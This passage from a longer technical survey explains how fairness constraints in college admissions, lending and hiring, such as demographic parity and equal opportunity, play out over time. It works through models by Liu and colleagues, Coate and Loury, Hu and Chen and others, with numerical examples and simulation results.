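Equal opportunity can even admit fewer members of the disadvantaged group than the unconstrained policy does. This happens when the unconstrained policy admits a smaller share of group A than of group B, but a larger share of A's potential successes than of B's. For example, let group A have 20% high scorers and 80% low, and let group B have 30% high scorers and 70% middle. The unconstrained college admits 20% of A and 30% of B. Those students account for 67% of A's potential successes but only 43% of B's, because many of B's middle scorers would have succeeded. If A is still a tenth of the applicants, the college's best way to equalise these shares is to cut A's admission rate to 13%. Group A's average gain then falls from $1,400 to about $910. Demographic parity cannot have this effect when the unconstrained policy admits a smaller share of A than of B.

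Fairness rules that raise group A's admission rate help in more cases if the institution systematically underestimates the group's scores, because it then selects too few of its members. If the college records five of group A's ten high scorers as middle scorers, the unconstrained policy admits only five people, and the group gains $350 per member instead of $700. Any admission rate between 5% and 50% then improves on the unconstrained policy, compared with 10% to 40% when the scores were accurate. The threshold for active harm is still 60%, so not every increase in admissions is beneficial.

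### The test on credit scores

Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, usually called the FICO data. The data include the distribution of scores, which run from 300 to 850, among Black and white borrowers, and the default rate at each score. Borrowers defaulted if they fell at least 90 days behind on a debt during the following 18 to 24 months. In the simulation, Liu and colleagues weighted the groups at 18% Black and 82% white and let repayment rates at a given score differ between them.

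The data did not record how a loan changed anyone's score. Liu and colleagues assumed that repayment raises it by 75 points and default lowers it by 150, so a borrower can expect to gain only if the chance of repayment is above 67%. They tried two assumptions about the bank:

| Bank's loss from a default, relative to its profit from a repaid loan | Repayment chance at which the bank breaks even | Simulated effect on Black borrowers |
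|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 80% | Demographic parity lowers the average score; the other two policies do not |
| 10 times | 91% | No policy causes active harm |

With the lower ratio, equal opportunity and the unconstrained policy had similar effects on the average score of Black borrowers. Demographic parity required so many loans to them that expected score losses from defaults outweighed gains from repayments. With the higher ratio, the bank was more selective with everyone, so the common lending rate under demographic parity was lower and no longer exceeded the harm threshold for Black borrowers.

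The test used real scores and repayment rates but simulated the later effects. It shows that the harm could occur with realistic differences between groups, but it doesn't show that any bank caused it. The result also depends on assumed credit score changes of 75 and 150 points, which have no obvious counterpart in college admissions.

### How far the assumptions matter

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one score may not capture enough about a college applicant, and suggest that several measures might be more suitable. Their main results also assume that people with the same score are equally likely to succeed in both groups. If group A's middle scorers succeeded 25% of the time instead of 45%, perhaps because they had less money to live on while studying, each would lose $1,250 on average by being admitted. Under demographic parity at 30%, group A would then gain $450 per member, less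 than the $700 it gets from the unconstrained policy.

**No effect on people who are rejected.** For lending, Liu and colleagues argue that a refusal has little effect on a credit score compared with a default. Wrongful rejections still matter in their model because they let the gap between groups grow. For other cases they offer a modified formula, in which Δ_p is the average effect of selection and Δ_n the average effect of rejection:

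$$\Delta\mu_j = \sum_x \pi_j(x)\,\big[\tau_j(x)\,\Delta_p(x) + (1-\tau_j(x))\,\Delta_n(x)\big]$$

If Δ_p − Δ_n rises with the score, the outcome curve keeps its general shape but moves up or down. The other results carry over only if the unconstrained policy still leaves the group no worse off, which may not be true. For example, if rejection lowers each rejected applicant's later earnings by $1,000 a year, the unconstrained policy's effect on group A changes from +$700 to −$200, because it rejects 90% of the group. Demographic parity yields +$350 at a 30% admission rate and −$900 at 80%. Compared with the unconstrained policy, parity's advantage at 30% grows from $350 to $550, and its disadvantage at 80% shrinks from $1,400 to $700.

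Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, reran the credit simulation with the same score changes, +75 points for repaying and −150 for defaulting, but also took 50 points from anyone the bank refused. With that penalty, a loan gives an applicant a better expected score than a refusal if their chance of repaying is above 44%, instead of 67%. They also examined how the same lending policy would perform for the bank when applicants came back with their new scores.

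Whether fairness reduced the bank's later losses depended on how it was defined. One version aimed to reduce the rejection rate of whichever group the bank rejected more often, without lowering any group's acceptance rate. Giving this aim some weight reduced the bank's later losses, which were lowest when the score threshold for Black applicants fell from about 655 to about 580 and the threshold for white applicants stayed the same. The other version aimed to equalise rejection rates, as demographic parity does. It raised the threshold for white applicants as well, and later losses were lowest when the bank gave fairness no weight.

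An institution can gain without making applicants better off. In another simulation, Valdrighi and colleagues assumed that scores could fall only after a default and could never rise. A bank that measured its success by the accuracy of its decisions then appeared to improve by lending to more Black applicants, because many of them defaulted and the bank could correctly reject them the next time. The argument about returning applicants also fits banks better than colleges, which seldom admit the same person twice.

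**A known change function.** The model takes Δ(x) as given, but a small error in it can reverse the conclusion. In the invented example, middle scorers benefit from admission only if failure costs them less than about $8,200 a year. The unconstrained college would have trouble checking this because it admits only high scorers and has no records of how middle scorers would do there. This is the selective labels problem again, and the missing outcomes are those that determine whether a modest increase in admissions helps. Later methods, such as the one in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022), try to learn the effects from recorded outcomes.

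**Unlimited places.** A bank can often make another loan, but a college has a limited number of places. Jabbari and Wang give this as the reason their version of the model does not cover college admissions. In the first version of the example, the unconstrained college admits 280 students. If it has only 280 places, demographic parity sets both admission rates at 28%. Eighteen middle scorers from group A replace 18 high scorers from group B. Group A gains $31,500 in total compared with the unconstrained policy, but group B loses $126,000. A study that followed only group A would miss group B's loss.

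Liu and colleagues modeled a single round of decisions because institutions usually review a policy after a set period, and because economic conditions might outweigh the policy's effects over a longer one. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) treats their model as a case of performative prediction, the study of predictions that change the population they describe. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) found that over many rounds, even groups that start out equal can become unequal under fair selection rules.

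### Aiming at the outcome directly

If an institution knows Δ(x), it does not need to rely on equal rates as an indirect way of helping a group. Liu and colleagues propose that it choose the policy that is best for group A, subject to a limit δ on how much utility it gives up:

$$\max_{\tau_A}\ \Delta\mu_A(\tau_A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{U}^{\text{unconstrained}} - \mathcal{U}(\tau) < \delta$$

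The solution is again a threshold. The institution raises group A's selection rate until it reaches the peak of the outcome curve or the limit of its budget, whichever comes first.

In the invented example, the peak is at 30%. To reach it, the college admits A's 20 middle scorers at a cost of 0.1 units each, or 2 units in all. If it were willing to give up only 1 unit, it could admit ten of them and group A would gain $875 per member. Group B's scores make no difference to this choice. With the 80/10/10 split, the comparison with demographic parity is stark:

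| Policy, with B split 80/10/10 | Group A admitted | Cost to the college | Change per member of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 10% | 0 | +$700 |
| Outcome-based | 30% | 2 units | +$1,050 |
| Demographic parity | 80% | 42 units | −$700 |

Liu and colleagues also analysed a milder form of demographic parity, which penalises a gap in selection rates without forbidding it. This can sometimes achieve the same result. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 units for each percentage point of the gap. The college loses only 0.1 units by admitting one more middle scorer from group A, so it admits all 20. It would lose 0.8 units by admitting a low scorer, so it stops at an admission rate of 30% for the group. If the penalty were above 0.8 units, the college would keep admitting low scorers until the rate reached 80%, which would harm the group the penalty was supposed to help.

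The outcome-based rule maximises group A's average gain, but this may not close the gap with group B. Jabbari and Wang studied a rule that limits the gap between the groups' average scores after selection. They proved that in a single round, a strict limit makes the institution lose nearly all of its utility in the worst case, even if the groups start with almost identical scores. Over many rounds, and under further assumptions, the loss can become small.

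The outcome-based rule may also be illegal because it uses a separate threshold for group A. Many applications of demographic parity and equal opportunity have the same problem. The rule also depends heavily on the estimate of Δ(x). If failure cost students $10,000 a year but the college believed it cost $5,000, the college would still admit the 20 middle scorers. Each would lose $1,000 on average, and group A would gain $400 per member, compared with $600 under the unconstrained policy.

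## Models in which employers, applicants and later generations respond

In the one-step model, a student who succeeds at college gains a fixed amount, whatever the admissions rule. This assumption is reasonable for credit scores, which a formula calculates from repayments. But employers set earnings, usually without knowing how productive a new graduate will be. A degree's value as evidence of productivity depends on whom the college admits. If a college lowers its cut-off for one group, employers may become more cautious about all of that group's graduates, including those who would have met the original cut-off.

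Employers practice statistical discrimination when they use group membership as evidence about an individual's productivity. This can affect people long before they look for work, because a student who expects employers to doubt her has less reason to acquire skills.

### Beliefs that confirm themselves

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, asked whether a quota can end a self-fulfilling stereotype. In their model, workers decide whether to invest in becoming qualified for a better job, for example by working hard at school. Employers see each worker's group and an imperfect test score, and give the better job to anyone who scores above a standard. They set a stricter standard for a group if they believe fewer of its members are qualified. Everyone in the same job earns the same, so discrimination affects earnings only through who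 gets which job.

A belief is self-confirming if it leads employers to set a standard that makes the belief true:

$$\pi = G\Big(\omega\,\big[F_u(s^*(\pi)) - F_q(s^*(\pi))\big]\Big)$$

Here π is the share of the group that employers believe is qualified, and s*(π) is the standard they set given that belief. F_u and F_q are the chances that an unqualified and a qualified worker score below the standard, so F_u − F_q is how much qualifying raises a worker's chance of meeting it. Multiplying this difference by ω, the value of the better job, gives the benefit of qualifying. G is the share of workers whose cost of qualifying is no higher than that benefit. When the equation has more than one solution, employers can hold different but correct beliefs about two groups that started out identical.

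An example adapted from Coate and Loury's shows how this happens. Workers' costs of qualifying are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the better job is worth 0.7 to them. Qualified workers pass the test 70% of the time, unqualified workers fail it 80% of the time, and all other results are unclear. An employer gains 2 units by promoting a qualified worker and loses 3 by promoting an unqualified one. The employer therefore promotes people with unclear results only if at least half of their group is qualified.

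If employers give a group the benefit of the doubt, qualifying raises a member's chance of promotion from 20% to 100%, which is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. As a result, 56% of the group qualify, which makes the employers' leniency worthwhile. If employers are strict, qualifying raises the chance from zero to 70%, which is worth 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Only 49% then qualify, which makes strictness worthwhile too. Group A, the disadvantaged group, can therefore remain at 49% while group B is at 56%.

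If the government requires equal promotion rates and group B makes up 95% of workers, employers can comply at the lowest cost by promoting group B as before and promoting more of group A, including some people who failed the test.

| | Group B | Group A, no quota | Group A, with quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 56% | 49% | 44% |
| Chance of promotion with an unclear result | 100% | 0% | 100% |
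| Chance of promotion after failing | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| Share in the better job | 65% | 34% | 65% |

Coate and Loury call this outcome "patronising". A study of earnings would show that the quota had closed the earnings gap, but the difference in skills would have grown from 7 to 12 percentage points, because people in group A now have a reasonable chance of promotion without qualifying. If the government lifted the quota, employers would become strict again and group A's share of better jobs would fall back to about a third.

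Group A's qualified share could in principle reach 56% under the quota, but it would not stay there. If the share fell one point short, employers would have to promote more people who had failed. This would weaken the incentive to qualify, and the next shortfall would be about 1.3 points.

The same quota closes the gap between the groups when the reward is smaller. If the better job is worth 0.6 and employers break even when 43% of a group is qualified, then without a quota 42% of group A and 48% of group B are qualified. With the quota, a one-point shortfall in group A shrinks to about 0.9 points at the next step, so the group gradually climbs to 48%. The government can then remove the quota without changing anyone's behaviour.

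A quota must end the stereotype if a stricter standard always reduces the share of workers promoted, even after allowing for its effect on how many qualify. As a rough guide, Coate and Loury say that this holds if the test reveals little about skills, or if the average worker's cost of qualifying exceeds the benefit even when the incentive is strongest. In the example, the average cost is 0.5, which is below the benefit of 0.56 in the first version and above the benefit of 0.48 in the second. Equal beliefs are not always a good outcome, because the groups can also become equal through a fall in group B's skills.

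Coate and Loury prefer a bonus for members of the disadvantaged group who reach the better job. The bonus raises the reward for qualifying at any given standard, whereas a large subsidy to employers, like a quota, can lower standards and weaken incentives. But if employers never promote members of the group, a bonus would have no effect because nobody could earn it, and a quota may be the only way to make progress.

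Laboratory results are more encouraging than the theory. Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007) tested the model in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* and easily reproduced the outcome in which the quota ends the stereotype. Where the theory predicted the patronising outcome, participants invested more than predicted, which the researchers attributed to a preference for certainty. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, found that subsidising firms to hire from the group facing discrimination nearly eliminated the discrimination. But an investment choice in a laboratory is a weak proxy for years of schoolwork.

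### Parity at the point of entry

Coate and Loury's quota applies to the final reward. Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, apply demographic parity earlier, in a temporary labour market that works like entry-level employment. Firms then hire as they like in the permanent market. College admission arguably resembles the temporary market, since it is a gateway to later competition.

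Workers first choose how much to invest in education. Education is easier to get for people with more ability and for members of a group with a better reputation. A group's reputation is the share of all its members who have recently done well at work. Firms in the temporary market must hire the same fraction of each group, so they accept less education from the group that finds it harder to get. In the permanent market, firms judge all workers on their own records, including those hired under the lower education standard, and pay the skilled wage only to those whose results suggest consistent effort.

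Hu and Chen prove that the groups' outcomes converge. Parity ensures that the workers hired from each group have the same range of ability, so the groups differ only in the share who are qualified. Suppose, for illustration, that qualified workers get good results 78% of the time and unqualified workers 48% of the time. A 20-point gap in qualifications then produces only a 6-point gap in results. A group's results determine its reputation, which determines what education costs its next cohort. If the 6-point gap in results leads to a gap in qualifications of no more than 6 points, the next gap in results is at most 1.8 points. As the gap disappears, firms would choose equal shares even without the parity rule.

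If firms instead set one education standard for everyone, fewer people from the low-reputation group enter the market. The people shut out still count towards the group's reputation, so education stays expensive for the group and the gap can last indefinitely.

The proof needs several conditions:

- Ability has the same distribution in both groups.
- Groups differ in the cost of education only because of their reputations.
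- A gap in reputation produces a gap in qualifications that is no larger.

The last condition is the most doubtful. If a small difference in reputation had a large effect on who could afford to study, the gap could persist or grow despite parity. Hu and Chen also show that the equal outcome leaves some people better off and nobody worse off than the unequal one, but only while firms want more skilled workers than they can find. Otherwise, extra skilled workers from one group can push down wages or take jobs from the other group. The model does not guarantee any kind of fairness before the groups reach equality.

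### What an employer infers from admission

In Hu and Chen's permanent market, a long work record eventually replaces guesses based on group. *Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action* (Kannan, Roth and Ziani, 2018) studies how an employer chooses among new graduates, who don't yet have such a record. In its model, college only selects and grades students and has no effect on their ability.

Ability within each group follows a bell curve. An applicant's exam score is her ability plus random error, and the college admits everyone above a cut-off. Her grade is her ability plus a separate random error. The employer knows the group averages, the cut-offs and how reliable the grades are, and hires a graduate if her expected ability, given all of this, is at least C, the cost of hiring her.

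Kannan and colleagues consider two goals. The first is that equally able applicants have the same chance of being admitted and then hired, which extends equal opportunity to the whole path from school to job. The second is that the employer has no reason to treat graduates with the same grade differently because of their group.

A single exam cut-off does not guarantee either goal. In an invented example, average ability is 60 in group B and 50 in group A. The standard deviation of ability is 10 in both groups, and the typical errors in the exam and in grades are also 10. The employer wants to hire people whose expected ability is at least 65.

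| | Group B | Group A |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 60: share admitted | 50% | 24% |
| Cut-off of 60: average ability of those admitted | 65.6 | 59.2 |
| Cut-off of 80: share admitted | 8% | 2% |
| Cut-off of 80: average ability of those admitted | 73.2 | 67.5 |

The averages differ even though everyone faced the same cut-off, partly because more of group A's admitted applicants were lucky on the exam. If the college withholds grades and uses a cut-off of 60, the employer hires all of its group B graduates and none from group A. If it uses a cut-off of 80, the employer hires everyone. Being hired then depends only on being admitted, and equally able applicants have the same chance of admission. Kannan and colleagues prove that a high enough common cut-off always achieves both goals when there are no grades, but the college then admits very few people, especially from group A.

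If the college keeps the cut-off of 80 but reports grades, the result no longer holds. A poor grade brings the employer's estimate closer to the group's average, which is lower for group A. The employer therefore requires a grade of about 50 from group B and about 60 from group A. A graduate with a true ability of 60 meets that requirement 83% of the time if she is in group B and 48% of the time if she is in group A.

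The college could make this employer require the same grade from both groups by lowering group B's exam cut-off to about 67 and leaving group A's at 80. Hiring would then be group-blind, but only because the disadvantaged group had faced a stricter admissions standard, which is the opposite of affirmative action. Equally able applicants would no longer have equal chances of admission. The college would also need to know the employer's hiring cost, because with the same cut-offs and a cost of 75, the required grades would be about 86 for group B and 88 for group A.

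Kannan and colleagues prove that, for a range of hiring costs, a college that gives informative grades cannot achieve even one of the goals unless it admits nobody. The proof concerns exact equality, and a difference between 86 and 88 might not matter much in practice. The size of the difference depends on the groups' averages and on how noisy the exam and grades are.

Kannan and colleagues note that some top business schools withhold grades. Withholding grades would achieve the two goals only if employers had no other informative signal, such as an interview or an internship. The model also assumes that exams and grades are unbiased. If the exam understated group A's ability, an employer who knew this would have reason to think more highly of the group's graduates. A college that raises its students' ability could also narrow the difference between groups, but the model assumes this cannot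 happen.

### Effects on the next generation

College can also affect the children of the people it admits. Heidari and Kleinberg (2021), in *Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility*, ask how a society should allocate college places if the goal is to have as many graduates as possible over all generations and equality is not valued for its own sake.

There are places for a share α of the population. Ability a is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A student succeeds with probability σa if she comes from a disadvantaged family and σa + τ if she comes from an advantaged one. If a disadvantaged student succeeds, her family becomes advantaged and her children gain the extra τ. The disadvantaged applicant is therefore the better choice when two applicants have the same chance of success, and even when her chance is slightly lower.

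How much lower depends on the discount factor γ, the value of a success in the next generation relative to one today. Heidari and Kleinberg prove that preferences are optimal only while the disadvantaged share of the population is above a tipping point:

$$\phi^* = 1-\frac{\alpha\sigma\,\big(1+\sqrt{1+2\tau P}\,\big)}{2\tau}, \qquad \text{where } P=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

P measures the society's patience and rises with γ. If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1 − α, the nearer of those limits applies. For example, let there be places for 30% of people, with σ = 0.6 and τ = 0.4. The ablest disadvantaged applicant then has a 60% chance of success. A society that cared only about the present would use the same threshold for everyone, and once the disadvantaged share fell to 55%, applicants from advantaged families with at least that chance would fill every place. With a longer view,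 it is worth admitting disadvantaged students well past that point:

| Annual discount rate (30-year generations) | Discount factor per generation | Preferences are optimal while the disadvantaged share is above |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.41 | 49% |
| 1% | 0.74 | 37% |
| 0.35% | 0.90 | 13% |
| 0.17% | 0.95 | 0% |

At a discount rate of 3% a year, the society stops giving preferences when about half of families are still disadvantaged, and from then on it admits none of their children. At rates below about 0.24%, it continues giving preferences until almost no disadvantaged families are left. Two people who agree on every fact about college could therefore disagree about preferences because they value future generations differently.

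The result also depends on families keeping their gains. If advantaged families lose their position more easily than disadvantaged ones rise, society has to keep giving preferences to maintain its progress. In Heidari and Kleinberg's simulations of this case, when the disadvantaged group was very large, the harms of strong preferences sometimes outweighed the benefits until the group had shrunk. The model leaves out racial discrimination and assumes that the children of newly advantaged parents do as well as those from long-advantaged families.

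Heidari and Kleinberg's society plans ahead. Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, consider a college that looks only at the current year and can tell exactly who is qualified. Their question is whether demographic parity eventually makes the groups equally qualified. The qualified share of a group, π, changes from one round to the next according to:

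$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t\, f_1 + (1-\pi_t)\, f_0$$

f₁ is the share of potentially qualified people who end up qualified, and f₀ is the share of the others who become qualified. Both depend on how many qualified and unqualified members of the group the college admits.

The college can satisfy parity in two ways. Suppose 60% of group B and 30% of group A are qualified. The college can turn away half of group B's qualified applicants and admit 30% of each group. Or it can admit every qualified applicant plus 43% of group A's unqualified applicants, which admits 60% of each group. As in the one-step model, it chooses the second if group B makes up a large enough share of applicants.

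Turning away qualified applicants leads to equality under fairly general conditions, but at a low level. Group A faces the same admissions policy as it would without parity, so it settles at the same level as it otherwise would, and group B falls to that level. If the groups would have settled at 30% and 60% without parity, both settle at 30%.

When the college instead admits unqualified applicants, group B follows its usual path. If the groups become equal, they do so at 60%. But equality is not guaranteed, because the effect on group A depends on whether admission helps unqualified students learn or discourages them. In some cases, parity prevents the groups from becoming equal when they would have done so without it. Mouzannar and colleagues connect this uncertainty to the mismatch hypothesis, the claim that students admitted through preferences would do better at less selective colleges.

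### Which data could tell the models apart

Each model has a different answer to the question of what an admissions or hiring rule changes later on:

| Model | What changes after the decision | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Coate and Loury | Skills, and employers' beliefs about them | Students study more or less when the rule changes |
| Hu and Chen | Group reputation, which affects the cost of education and later wages | Education becomes more affordable for younger members of a group after older ones succeed |
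| Kannan and colleagues | Employers' beliefs, with skills fixed | Graduates with the same grades have different job prospects, and the difference changes with admissions cut-offs |
| Heidari and Kleinberg | The status of the next generation's parents | Children of people who were narrowly admitted do better than children of those narrowly rejected |
| Mouzannar and colleagues | The share of a group that is qualified | Qualifications rise or fall across the whole group, including people who never apply |

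Earnings at 33 would not be enough to choose between these models. If the earnings gap between two groups narrowed after a college introduced preferences, the cause could be better skills, more favourable beliefs among employers, or a quota that employers were meeting by promoting less qualified people. A researcher would also need a measure of skill, taken before and after the rule changed, that neither the college nor employers had used. The distribution of skill in each group stays the same in Kannan and colleagues' model but can rise or fall in Coate and Loury's.

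Following the same workers over time would help to show whether a pay gap comes from employers' beliefs or from differences in skill. *Discrimination and learning* (Williams, 2015), a set of lecture slides, describes how the economists Joseph Altonji and Charles Pierret tested for statistical discrimination by modelling what employers learn about workers. If employers start out relying on group averages, a pay gap between equally skilled people should shrink as employers see more of each person's work, but there is no reason to expect the same of a gap caused by differences in skill.

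What happens after a policy ends can also help distinguish between these models. If the quota was patronising, the disadvantaged group should quickly lose its better jobs. If Hu and Chen are right and the groups have already converged, removing the rule should make little difference. A loss of jobs would be harder to interpret, because it could also mean that the rule ended before the groups had fully converged.

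Mouzannar and colleagues point out that their equation could describe real changes in qualifications or only changes in who applies, so data on applicants alone can mislead. California's ban on affirmative action, for example, discouraged some well-qualified minority students from applying. Test scores for everyone leaving school would distinguish a change in qualifications from a change in who applies.

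Heidari and Kleinberg's model will take the longest to test. If someone applied to college at 18 in 1998 and had a child at 30, that child would turn 33 in 2043.

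## Simulated populations and rules trained on late outcomes

Researchers can solve the models described so far with pen and paper because each one follows only one or two responses to a decision. The equations usually become too hard to solve once a college refits its admissions rule every year, applicants react to earlier decisions and some people apply more than once. Researchers can instead run a simulation, in which a computer creates a population of imaginary applicants, applies a selection rule, updates people's scores using assumed probabilities, and repeats these steps for hundreds or thousands of rounds. The results depend on the assumptions just as much as in a one-step model, but there are more assumptions, and it is harder to tell which ones matter.

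In 2020, D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues extended Liu and colleagues' lending model from one round to many. Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, describes a 100-step run in which a bank that followed equal opportunity gave the disadvantaged group significantly more loans than a profit-maximising bank did, but lent to too many people who could not repay. The group's average credit score fell, and the gap between the groups grew wider than under the profit-maximising bank. Whether the group was better off depends on whether one measures welfare by loans or by credit scores.

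### What a round represents

A simulated round has no fixed length, so a long run can represent an implausibly long period. Jabbari and Wang simulated 100 rounds, which would last 200 years if each round were a two-year loan, or 1,500 years if each ran from admission at 18 to earnings at 33. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, ran a simulated lender for 3,000 episodes of 100 time units each, which comes to more than 800 years if a unit is a day. Results from runs this long show where a system would settle if nothing else changed, and are not forecasts.

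Lending simulations usually return the same people to the applicant pool with updated scores. A college mostly sees new applicants each year, so any effect on later rounds has to reach different people. *Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Multi-Agent Selection with Positive Reinforcement* (Puranik, Guldogan and colleagues, 2024) examines how a slight preference for an under-represented group in one round of admissions or hiring may lead more of its members to apply in the next. Returning applicants are more plausible in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026), which simulates a school choosing students for a course that prepares them for ENEM, Brazil's national high school exam, and returns everyone to the pool afterwards.

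Simulations also differ in how they model the effects of a refusal. Jabbari and Wang leave a rejected applicant's score unchanged. In the Brazilian simulation, every student's chance of passing declines with age, and a place on the course raises that chance. Palit and colleagues let refusals affect who applies. Their simulator contains 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with characteristics based on a dataset of adults' incomes. A group applies more often when it is richer than average and when the lender has recently approved its members.

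A rule that compares only applicants can fail because of this kind of feedback. Palit and colleagues trained a lender to follow equal opportunity, and the difference in approval rates between men and women soon fell to about one percentage point. But men started out richer, so they applied more. By the end, they had made four times as many applications as women and received four times as many loans per person. The share of women who received a loan in each episode peaked at 5–7% and then fell to 1.8%. The final wealth gap was 1,087 units, slightly smaller than the 1,181 under a lender that ignored fairness.

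A lender that Palit and colleagues trained to reduce the wealth gap itself ended with a gap of only 47 and still earned about two-thirds of the maximum profit. This required a learning method that took applicants' reactions into account. With a standard method, the lender overshot the same goal by a wide margin, and women's wealth grew about five times as fast as men's. Borrowers who default in the simulator lose no wealth, so it can show a group missing out on gains but not becoming poorer by borrowing, which is the central harm in Liu and colleagues' model.

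### Equal every year, unequal overall

A researcher can compare the groups in every round, over the whole run or only at the end, and the results may differ. Srinivasan reports that equal opportunity at every step of the lending simulation did not produce equal opportunity over the whole run. Suppose a college has room for 80% of its qualified applicants one year and 40% the next, and admits the same percentage of each group each year. If a larger share of one group's qualified applicants apply in the first year, that group will have a higher admission rate over the two years combined.

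| | Group A: qualified | Group A: admitted | Group B: qualified | Group B: admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | 8 | 90 | 72 |
| Year 2 | 90 | 36 | 10 | 4 |
| **Both years** | **100** | **44** | **100** | **76** |

The college satisfies equal opportunity in each year, but over both years combined it admits 44% of group A's qualified applicants and 76% of group B's, because most of group A applied when places were scarce.

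*Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* describes measures that avoid this problem by adding up each group's results over time before comparing them. Jabbari and Wang instead measure the gap in average scores at the end of the run. Their measure suits a bank that has the same customers throughout, but a college admits a new class each year, so equality between the groups in the thirtieth class does not help people who were wrongly rejected from the first class.

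### Ten more classes before the first result

Most simulated lenders learn whether a borrower repaid before their next round of decisions. A college that cares about earnings has to wait much longer. Suppose it adopts a new admissions rule for the class entering in autumn 2026 and plans to refit the rule every year, using earnings ten years after entry. The first results arrive in autumn 2036, after the college has admitted ten more classes (2027 to 2036) without any evidence of how the new rule affects earnings. The class entering in 2037 is the first that can benefit from such evidence, and its own results will arrive in 2047.

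Yearly refitting can make matters worse. Suppose that group A's applicants go on to earn $10,000 a year less than group B's, and that the college can alter this gap by changing its admission rates. Each year it makes a correction equal to half of the latest gap it has observed. If results were immediate, the gap would shrink to $5,000, then $2,500, and so on. With a ten-year delay, the college overshoots:

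| Entering class | Latest class with known earnings | Gap in that class | Gap in the entering class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | None under the new rule | – | $10,000 |
| 2037 | 2026 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 2038 | 2027 | $10,000 | $0 |
| 2039 | 2028 | $10,000 | −$5,000 |
| 2040 | 2029 | $10,000 | −$10,000 |

By 2040 the gap is as large as it was at the start, but in the opposite direction. The college will repeat the same $5,000 correction for every class up to 2047, because all the earnings it can see until then belong to students who entered before the first correction. It could avoid this by making one correction and waiting for the result, or by keeping track of corrections whose effects haven't appeared yet.

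Delayed outcomes do little harm in some experiments. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) tests a method that repeatedly chooses between prediction models over 50,000 rounds. Outcome delays averaging 1,000 rounds reduced the method's accuracy by at most 0.05 points. But 1,000 rounds is only 2% of the run, whereas a ten-year wait for earnings data is a third of a 30-year admissions policy. The delays were also random, with about a tenth of outcomes arriving within 105 rounds, so the method could start learning almost at once, while an admissions policy would have to wait the full ten years for any student's ten-year earnings.

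While it waits for real outcomes, a college could train its model on the model's own predictions. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (2024) examines systems that retrain this way while applicants adapt to the rule. Such a system can accept more and more people even as the share who are qualified falls. Imposing a standard fairness constraint in every round of retraining may not help the disadvantaged group in the long run.

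### When a fairer rule costs less later

In the credit simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues described earlier, a fairer lending rule reduced a bank's later losses. This illustrates a more general result. They begin with rules that are efficient on existing data, meaning the bank cannot make any of them fairer without losing money. They then let each rule change applicants' scores and apply it again to the changed population. Some rules that were efficient at first are now worse than a fairer rule for the bank, for applicants or for both, and better for neither.

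The explanation lies with applicants near the bank's break-even point. Suppose the bank earns 1 unit from a repaid loan and loses 5 from a default, so it breaks even when the chance of repayment is 83.3%. A loan to someone just below that point costs the bank almost nothing on average. If she repays, her score rises, and her chance of repaying the next loan might be 93%. That second loan is worth 0.93 − 0.35 = 0.58 units to the bank. If she defaults, her score falls and the bank turns her down next time, at no further cost. She repays the first loan 83.3% of the time, so making it creates an expected later profit of about 0.48 units. The general formula is:

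$$\text{later gain} = c\,(\alpha^{+}-\bar{c})$$

Here c is the bank's loss from a default, c̄ is its break-even chance of repayment, and α⁺ is the chance that a break-even applicant who has repaid once will repay again. In the example, 5 × (0.93 − 0.833) is about 0.48.

Valdrighi and colleagues call a fairness goal Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, if it is to help whichever group is worse off. They proved that a bank with such a goal should give fairness more than a tiny weight, provided that a break-even applicant from the disadvantaged group costs the bank less after acceptance than after rejection. Some fairer rule will then do at least as well for both sides in the next round, and better for one of them. If the goal is equal rates instead, the bank may also reject more of the advantaged group, so the result requires that the bank's gain on the disadvantaged group outweigh this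 loss and that the disadvantaged group not overtake the other.

The case for fairness was stronger when a successful loan benefited the borrower more. Valdrighi and colleagues varied this benefit in the FICO data, using a Rawlsian goal and a fairness weight ranging from 0 to 1. As before, a default lost the borrower 150 points and a refusal 50. At a fairness weight of 0, the threshold for Black applicants was about 655.

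| Points gained by repaying | Repayment chance above which a loan raises the expected score | Fairness weights that a fairer rule beats | Black applicants' threshold at the top of that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 80% | Below about 0.09 | About 620 |
| 75 | 67% | Below about 0.19 | About 580 |
| 150 | 50% | Below about 0.27 | About 550 |

The threshold for white applicants did not change in any of the three cases. But the comparison counts the bank's losses only in the second round, so it leaves out the cost of the extra loans in the first, which is tiny just below the break-even point but grows as the threshold falls. It also measures applicants' interests by how often the bank rejects them, not by whether a loan helps them.

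A bank that judges itself by accuracy can appear to gain from defaults, as in the simulation described earlier, and an example with one applicant shows how. She has a 50% chance of repaying a loan. If she repays, her chance of repaying the next one stays the same, but if she defaults, it drops to 20%. If the bank refuses her now, its next decision about her has a 50% chance of being wrong. If it lends and she defaults, it can then refuse her with only a 20% chance of error. Lending therefore lowers the bank's expected error on the next decision from 50% to 35%, but only because it lowers her average chance of repaying from 50% to 35%, so a bank that judged itself by profit would see no improvement.

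### Expensive in one round, cheap over many

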